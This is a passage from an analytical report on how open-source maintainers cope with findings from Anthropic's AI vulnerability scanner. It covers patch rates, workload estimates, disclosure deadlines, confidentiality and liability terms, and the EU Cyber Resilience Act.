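The more accurate bundle takes more than twice as long because it contains 32 more flaws to fix. Those hours are better spent, but the maintainers still have to find the time. A team with ten spare hours a week would need about 24 weeks. A volunteer with three hours a week, like some of Stenberg's colleagues, would need a year and a half.

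If 94% of the reports are correct, a perfect reviewer who removed every false one would save the maintainers three hours out of 238, while sending half as many reports would save 119. If only 30% are correct, the same reviewer would save 35 hours out of 110. But sending fewer reports only postpones the work, and the unreported flaws stay open to attack in the meantime.

Checking a report may take longer than fixing the flaw, the reverse of what the assumed times imply. Stenberg wrote that it usually does. Ulises Gascón of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js, agrees in a guide for maintainers. The guide is summarised on *SEIRs*, Alpha-Omega's website for a programme that pays security engineers to help open-source projects. With four hours to check a report and one to fix a flaw, the accurate bundle would take 247 hours, 12 of them on false reports. The inaccurate one would take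 215 hours, 140 of them on false reports. Filtering out false reports would still save little time in the accurate bundle, where 94% of reports are true. But a reviewer whose verdicts the maintainers trusted could also shorten the checking of true reports, which would take up most of the hours in that bundle.

The estimate also counts every duplicate as a new flaw to fix, and it excludes the time needed to write advisories, request CVEs and prepare releases.

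Releasing security fixes can take substantial work. The developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, maintain several versions at once and prepare each security fix separately for every affected version. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*, reports that one set of security releases in November 2025 required 39 separate code changes and came out later than scheduled. Drupal's release managers calculate that six advisories affecting seven versions could require up to 86 changes, or about 14 per advisory. This is partly because, under a 2011 policy, developers build each security release on the previous release instead of the latest code. The policy keeps unrelated changes out of the update, but developers then have to reconcile two histories of the same code.

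### How many reported flaws have patches

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported findings. By 2 November, it listed 629 patches for 5,087 findings. These counts cover Anthropic's whole disclosure programme, not just OSS Scanner.

| Date (2026) | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 October | 6,157 | 516 | 8% |
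| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The reported total fell by 1,070 in October because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports duplicated its other reports. It stopped counting those, along with some findings it had withdrawn. It must have removed more than 1,070, since it also sent new reports that month, but it has not published how many it removed for each reason. This correction accounts for about half of October's rise in the share of reports patched. With the old total of 6,157, the share would have reached only 10%.

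Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reported findings, or 71%, by November. Anthropic calls these findings "acknowledged", but a response can also be a rejection. Most findings seem to have received a response but no patch. At least 3,006 of the acknowledged findings were unpatched, about twice the 1,452 that had received no response.

#### Why patches lag behind reports

Many of the reports are recent, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a "lagging indicator" because patches take a long time to create. Some findings will never be patched because they are false positives sent without review, or real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic may also miss fixes that projects release without an advisory.

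The delay doesn't explain everything, however. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the findings reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those findings in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have gone to later reports. Removing duplicates from the May total would raise the share somewhat.

Patching hasn't sped up much either. Maintainers patched about 96 findings a month between late May and early October, and 113 in October. At October's pace, patching the remaining 4,458 findings would take more than three years. A surge of patches for this autumn's reports could still shorten that considerably.

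A patch protects people only once they install it. *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 25 November that attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Drupal's installer, which Anthropic's scanner had found. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to patch it. At least some of the scanner's findings therefore matter a great deal to attackers.

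### Why one count found only 217 fixes

VulnCheck's 9 November review found far fewer fixes. It counted 217 findings marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to send (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine).

The reported findings in that count add up to 5,083, almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087, so the disagreement is about which of them have fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in the KIberblick article *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted fixes by the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported finding for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so it is unclear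 why the other 412 lack that status.

The figure of 629 is the better measure of what maintainers have done. VulnCheck's own search of advisories, code changes and the ledger found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which supports a number well above 217. Projects usually publish a CVE together with a fix, although one finding can receive several CVEs.

The ledger is an especially poor guide to recent progress. VulnCheck's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), counted 202 fixes. The November review found only 15 more, while the dashboard shows 113 new patches in October alone.

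In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 is therefore evidence of poor sorting by Anthropic, and little evidence of whether outsiders are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck also misreads the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which Cornelißen thinks may explain the sharp tone of its review. VulnCheck's main complaint holds even after these corrections, because by either count, most of the flaws Anthropic has reported still have no known fix.

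### Workload at other projects

Other projects have also seen a steep rise in security work this year. Their figures combine reports from many finders and tools, so they show how busy maintainers already were when OSS Scanner arrived but not how much work it added.

#### The Linux kernel

In August, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a chart of CVEs fixed per release. The Russian news report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. The increase shows that a large project with many paid developers can roughly triple its output of fixes. It doesn't mean that each release contained hundreds of dangerous flaws, because the kernel's developers assign CVEs very readily.

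That output strained kernel maintainers, whom Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes as "completely overwhelmed". The people who install the fixes also had trouble keeping up. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days in July. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, responded that reviewing and patching each flaw individually was becoming impractical. One alternative Schaumann suggested was to update every machine weekly, though large organisations with slow testing would find that difficult.

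The pressure on the kernel may be easing. In November, Torvalds wondered whether the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). His impression came from one early test version of the next release and concerned patches in general. Finders may also run out of easy flaws in one project while just starting on others.

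#### Drupal, WordPress and smaller ecosystems

Drupal's *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026) reports that the project issued more security advisories from June to October 2026 than in the previous 30 months. The monthly number rose from about eight early in the year to 28 in June and 106 in October. Drupal credits a paid team with keeping the process moving. The team's fixers, reviewers and infrastructure engineers worked part time alongside Drupal's volunteers. Drupal has no comparison without the paid team, but volunteers used to eight advisories a month probably could not have prepared 106 on their own.

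WordPress, another system for building websites, had a backlog of reports by August. *The Core Security Initiative* (WordPress, 2026) calls the surge in reports "a good problem to have" because more scrutiny makes the software safer. WordPress planned to recruit more people to work through the open reports and to automate more of the testing and release process so that fixes would ship predictably.

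Smaller communities started with far fewer CVEs. Software written in the programming languages Erlang and Elixir went from one CVE in January to 80 in August, according to Alpha-Omega. OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits, has six researchers working through a backlog of about 450 reported issues.

Individual maintainers may have the hardest time, because they often look after code they wrote years ago. *Vibing Drupal* describes how Rockowitz fixed more than 20 security issues, some of them years old, in Webform, a Drupal add-on that Rockowitz mostly built a decade ago, when there was more time for it. OpenAI's coding tool Codex sometimes wrote sloppy code, and Rockowitz had to push it to reproduce the harder problems, but it helped find their causes and solutions. AI had increased the pressure on Rockowitz, but it also made the old backlog manageable.

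Maintainers have to divide their time between security reports and other contributions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that almost a third of the proposed code changes they received were low quality or AI-generated. Their main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout. Even a large project, then, may not have people to spare for a new batch of vulnerability reports.

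### What could reduce the load

#### Ready patches

In the estimate above, fixing takes 188 of the 238 hours for an accurate bundle. If good patches halved the fixing time, they would save 94 hours, compared with three for perfect filtering.

The time saved depends on how many patches are good. In the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers used 17% of explicitly AI-generated fixes. At that rate, about eight of the 47 patches would be usable. If each cut the fixing time from four hours to one, the project would save 24 hours, but spending half an hour on each of the other 39 would use up about 20 of those hours. Anthropic's patches may be better than those in the study, and even a failed patch can help a maintainer understand the flaw, but a report that includes a patch may still leave the maintainer to do the repair.

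Some organisations are trying to do more of that work for maintainers. Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies led by the security company Chainguard, removes duplicate findings and groups the rest before sending them to projects. By late June, it had produced more than 2,000 patches from over 20,000 findings, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Removing duplicates across finders is especially useful because Anthropic can only do this within its own reports, without seeing those of other finders.

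#### Severity thresholds

Letting a project refuse findings below a chosen severity would cut its workload immediately. If curl had accepted only findings rated medium or above, its first bundle would have contained one report instead of 45, and that report described a real vulnerability. The team would have missed the other four vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs, all of which it judged minor.

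A threshold is reliable only if the severity ratings are accurate. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If a project's findings were similar, a threshold of high would remove few reports and let through many that were exaggerated. It could also hide a serious flaw that Claude had underrated. A threshold would be safer if Anthropic also sent a one-line summary of each finding it held back, so maintainers could ask for any that looked worrying.

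#### Smaller batches and pauses

Sending 50 reports in ten batches of five lets maintainers correct a misunderstanding before the scanner repeats it, although it doesn't reduce the total work if the reports stay the same. Curl's team could have explained its stricter definition of a vulnerability after five mislabelled bugs instead of 36. This works only if the scanner uses the correction before it sends the next batch.

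The Linux kernel now requires a finder to send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending others (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). The finder must also answer questions within seven days, or the maintainers will probably drop the report. Reproducers must arrive as plain text, not in an archive like the one curl received. These rules put more of the effort on the finder, who can easily automate the search but not the maintainers' attention.

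Pausing OSS Scanner is useful before a release or during a holiday. A pause stops the scanner from adding reports, but the existing ones still need handling, and other people can keep reporting flaws. Under the assumed handling times, a team with ten hours a week can handle about two accurate reports a week. If it receives more than that on average, it will need repeated pauses or more people.

#### Paying people to check and fix

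More skilled people would help with nearly every part of the work, including the parts that patches and thresholds don't address. Alpha-Omega's programme has placed 26 security engineers in 11 open-source ecosystems since May. They check findings before passing them on, help to write fixes, and coordinate releases. Alpha-Omega projects that they will validate, triage or remediate about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 per engineer per week. The projection is based on two-week surveys of the engineers. It includes findings that nobody has fixed yet, so the number of completed repairs is probably much lower.

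An engineer working inside the project's community can learn its threat model and stay until the fix is out. In the reviewed route, a security firm hired by Anthropic can confirm a flaw and then leave the fix to volunteers.

Two small programmes that check findings before reporting them have had much higher fix rates than Anthropic's 12%. Maintainers fixed 56% of the 99 flaws reported in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, and Cornelißen says projects have fixed 80% of the 120 findings reported by KIberblick's own scanning service. Anthropic reported an average of 7.5 findings per project, which is no higher than the averages for these programmes. The comparison is rough, because both programmes chose only a handful of projects and the number of findings varies widely across Anthropic's 680. But it suggests that the number of reports isn't the only obstacle, and that attention to each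 project may raise the share that gets fixed.

A modest amount of funding is available for this kind of work. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic and six other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega is one of the two bodies managing the money.

#### The Defender Advantage Fund

Anthropic's largest contribution is the Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, which will give $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. It had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations.

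TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers" and that the fund helps projects that already have people to run the model. The objection is partly right. Credits can't pay someone to decide whether a flaw falls within the threat model or to take responsibility for a release, but they can pay for drafting and testing patches, which is a large share of the work if fixing takes longer than checking.

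The fund could still help projects without spare staff, because grants also go to organisations that support maintainers. For example, a foundation with its own security engineers could use the credits to prepare fixes for a library that two volunteers maintain. This depends on Anthropic choosing such organisations and on someone else paying the engineers.

Cash would be more flexible than credits. Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, $35 million would pay for 175 engineers for a year, nearly seven times as many as Alpha-Omega's programme has now. Cash would also cost Anthropic more, since providing $35 million in credits probably costs it much less than that amount. A grant that combined credits with salaries would let the same organisation draft patches and employ people to check them.

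## Deadlines, secrecy and liability for unreviewed findings

Projects that receive more reports than they can handle will leave some unread, at least for a while. For findings that humans have reviewed, Anthropic sets a date after which it aims to publish the flaw even if the project hasn't fixed it. It sets no such date for findings that OSS Scanner sends without human review. The service agreement also requires maintainers to keep each report secret until they have fixed the flaw. These rules therefore allow a real vulnerability in an unread report to stay unfixed and secret indefinitely.

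### When a deadline applies

An OSS Scanner finding reaches the project with no deadline. Anthropic may later have a person check it. If that person confirms the flaw, Anthropic allows 90 days before publication, according to KIberblick. This period can start when Anthropic tells the project about the confirmation, no matter how long ago the scanner sent its email.

Suppose OSS Scanner emails 30 reports to the two maintainers of an image library on 10 November 2026. One report describes a real, high-severity flaw that lets a malicious image run code. The maintainers check the first ten and run out of time before reaching it.

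If nobody at Anthropic reviews a finding, no deadline starts, whether the maintainers fix the flaw the following week, reject the report by mistake or never open it.

Now suppose a reviewer confirms the flaw, and Anthropic tells the maintainers on 1 December. The 90 days end on 1 March 2027, which is 111 days after the scanner's email. Anthropic then aims to publish the flaw whether or not the library has a fix. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic may allow another 14 days if the maintainers ask for them and are making progress. If they release a patch sooner, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but it generally holds back the full technical details for some weeks to give users time to install the patch.

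#### Shorter deadlines from 2027

Reviewed reports will soon have shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, sets out the changes.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
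| Contacting an outside coordinator if the project doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

The update doesn't apply to findings without human review, and Anthropic gives OSS Scanner's findings as an example. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that the company had not said which deadline those findings follow. The simplest reading is that the October rule still applies, so these findings have no deadline until someone confirms them.

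The rules are less clear when the scanner sends a finding in 2026 and a person confirms it in 2027. By then the finding has had human review, so the exception may no longer cover it. If Anthropic treats the confirmation as a new report, a high-severity flaw gets 30 days, but if it goes by the date of the scanner's original email, the old 90-day period applies. In the image library's case, a confirmation on 15 January could lead to publication on 14 February or 15 April. The February date is about two weeks earlier than the deadline set by a December confirmation, so a later confirmation could give the maintainers an earlier deadline.

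### Why unreviewed findings have no deadline

KIberblick criticises the service on other grounds but accepts that a 90-day deadline on unreviewed findings would be unfair. A deadline pushes a project to protect its users from a real flaw. If nobody has confirmed the flaw, the project has to disprove the claim before the deadline or see it published.

The curl project's first bundle shows how heavy that burden could be. All 45 findings arrived on the same day, and the scanner rated none of them high or critical. Under the 2027 periods, the team would have had 45 days to handle them, which means one report every day, including weekends. The team eventually accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities.

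Publishing a false report could also do harm. The fix suggested in one of curl's 45 findings would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. If Anthropic had published that report with the fix, someone who maintains their own copy of curl might have applied it.

Under OSS-Fuzz's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, Google publishes each unreviewed report after 90 days or once a fix is out, whichever comes first. Projects get up to 14 more days if they have scheduled a patch. The deadline works because each report describes a failure that occurred when the fuzzer ran the code, so published reports are rarely false. OSS Scanner's reports also contain a model's judgement about what an attacker could do, and at curl that judgement was usually wrong. OSS Scanner's lack of a deadline is therefore reasonable for now, but it would be harder to justify if the scanner became better at telling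 vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

### Real flaws that nobody follows up

According to KIberblick, the rule's drawback is that a real finding can get lost in a pile of reports, with no deadline and nobody following up on it. The finding then stays in the maintainers' inbox and Anthropic's database, and the software's users don't know about it.

Anthropic's reasons for shortening its other deadlines strengthen this objection. Anthropic no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Human review doesn't change that risk. Yet from January, a report of a serious flaw will have a 30-day deadline if a human has reviewed it and no deadline otherwise.

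Deadlines haven't guaranteed publication on the reviewed route either. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten unpublished findings already past the 90 days and 168 more that soon would be. In November, Anthropic said it still had overdue high and critical findings, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. But the missed deadlines did prompt Anthropic to contact those projects again. Unreviewed findings can't become overdue, so Anthropic has no similar reason to follow up on them.

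Users can't rely on Anthropic's public ledger to warn them. VulnCheck describes 7,349 of the programme's findings as "made public", but most of these are flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers and not marked as fixed in the ledger. Until Anthropic discloses a finding, it publishes a hash in place of the details, so users can't see what to protect themselves against.

Anthropic could follow up without publishing anything. If a project hadn't responded to a high or critical finding after 30 days, the company could send a private reminder and move the finding to the front of the queue for human review. The usual deadline would apply once a reviewer confirmed the flaw, and maintainers would have received only one extra email if the report turned out to be false. This approach would still miss serious flaws that Claude had rated too low.

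### What the service agreement requires

KIberblick also argues that the agreement leaves the project with all the risk. Some of the terms are usual for something free, but others matter more when nobody has checked the reports.

#### Liability

Anthropic accepts no liability for what follows from a report and limits its total liability to $1,000. Such terms are common, and maintainers generally offer their own users no better. The Government of Canada's *Open First Whitepaper* says that most open-source licences disclaim every warranty they can. It quotes the Mozilla Public License as typical, which leaves users with "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the software.

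A project's licence therefore usually gives some protection to a volunteer who releases a bad patch from the scanner. Maintainers who sell support, as some of curl's do, face a greater financial risk. If one of the scanner's patches broke a customer's systems, the maintainers could owe the customer far more than the $1,000 they might recover from Anthropic.

#### The duty to check

Maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch before they change anything. AI companies routinely tell users to check a model's output, and a careful maintainer would test a stranger's patch anyway. Checking takes more work with OSS Scanner because the maintainers may be the first people to read the report, whereas on the reviewed route a security firm has usually confirmed the flaw first.

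KIberblick describes the duty as covering what maintainers do before they change their code. It doesn't appear to require them to read every report by a particular date. A project that leaves 20 reports unopened would probably not break the agreement, which is fair to volunteers but doesn't help their users.

#### Confidentiality

The reports are Anthropic's confidential material, and maintainers must keep them secret until they fix the flaw. Secrecy before a fix is normal in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but usually it has an end date and the project can choose to publish a flaw in its own software earlier.

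The secrecy term fits unreviewed reports badly because some of them describe nothing that needs fixing. Read literally, it would require maintainers to keep a false report secret forever. They couldn't show it to another project that had received the same mistaken claim, or publish it as evidence of the scanner's accuracy. The same problem arises with real bugs that a project decides not to fix. Anthropic could solve it by ending the secrecy once the maintainers have fixed the flaw or rejected the report.

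The meaning of "fixed" also matters. For serious flaws, curl may send a draft advisory and the patch to operating-system distributors up to seven days before a release. The fix exists then, but users can't install it yet. A strict reading of the agreement might forbid this useful step, though Anthropic would have little reason to object to it.

#### Use of data for training

Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train models on what users enter and what the models return, though users can opt out. If the company applies similar terms to OSS Scanner, the reports and the project's private guidance are a greater concern than its code, which anyone can already read. The reports and guidance may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

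Maintainers' verdicts on the findings would be especially valuable for training because they show where the AI misjudged a project's threat model. Projects might gladly supply them in return for better reports. But the terms should make clear that projects would be giving Anthropic expert corrections as well as receiving a free service.

### When a project has different rules

Two of OSS Scanner's rules conflicted with curl's when the project enrolled.

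#### Confidential reports and a public tracker

Stenberg posted all 45 findings on GitHub before the team had fixed them, in line with curl's policy for minor flaws. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still open and public. Posting them broke the agreement's confidentiality term, at least on a literal reading.

Stenberg mentions no objection from Anthropic. Anthropic may have tolerated the practice, or agreed to it when it accepted the project. But it doesn't appear to have announced a general exception, so smaller projects can't safely assume they may do the same.

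The conflict also arises with serious flaws. After dealing with a vulnerability report, curl publishes it whether or not it was valid, so a false report of a critical flaw would become public even though the team had fixed nothing.

Handling flaws in public helps attackers as well as volunteers, but Stenberg points out that it also gives operating-system distributors earlier notice of fixes. Maintainers are better placed than Anthropic to weigh these effects for their own software, which is a good reason to let each project decide whether to handle flaws in public.

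Curl's openness has also provided evidence about the scanner. By 9 November, VulnCheck could see 34 of the reports and counted 19 rejected as vulnerabilities, six confirmed as low severity and nine still under assessment. The curl team initially judged only five of all 45 to be vulnerabilities, which shows the risk of drawing conclusions from unfinished triage. Still, outsiders could read the reports and the maintainers' reasons. If curl had kept every finding secret until it fixed the flaw, nobody outside the project could have examined the four that described no real problem.

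Anthropic could avoid similar conflicts by adding a line to each project's settings file that lists the severities the project handles in public. Until then, maintainers with a public process should ask for written permission when they apply.

#### Reports by email

OSS Scanner sends its findings by email. The curl project doesn't accept emailed reports because its team loses track of them and can't easily disclose them afterwards. KIberblick raises a similar concern, that a real flaw could be forgotten in an inbox, but curl's maintainers treat this as a practical problem they already know about.

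Curl in effect agreed to an exception, since every project must give a contact address when it enrols. Stenberg then filed the first bundle's findings in the tracker by hand, and each one carried a label until the team had decided on it, which kept the bundle from getting lost.

Anthropic would do better to file reports where each project wants them. It could use a private tracker for serious flaws and a public one for minor flaws if the project allows it. Maintainers could then see which findings nobody had dealt with, even if Anthropic never set a deadline.

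### Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, doesn't require manufacturers to report unverified findings. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must notify the authorities of a vulnerability in their product only when they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

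An OSS Scanner report isn't evidence of an attack, even if it includes a working exploit, because the scanner runs the exploit only in its own container. Human review doesn't trigger the duty either, even if a security firm confirms that the flaw is real and critical, as long as nobody knows of an attack.

Once a manufacturer learns of an attack, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Separate duties cover severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and sometimes all users.

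Volunteers who publish software without making money from it are generally not manufacturers under the Act, but a company that sells a product containing their code usually is one. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use can count as "open-source software stewards", which have lighter duties.

The Act could still conflict with OSS Scanner's confidentiality term. Suppose a company maintains an enrolled project, and attackers start using a flaw that the scanner has reported but the company hasn't fixed. The company would have to notify the authorities within a day, but the agreement would require it to keep the report secret. A legal duty would normally take priority, and many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures required by law. A company should check that this one does before it enrols.

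Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities in their products without delay, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. A manufacturer may find it harder to justify leaving an unreviewed report unread for months, even though the report still won't prove that a vulnerability exists.
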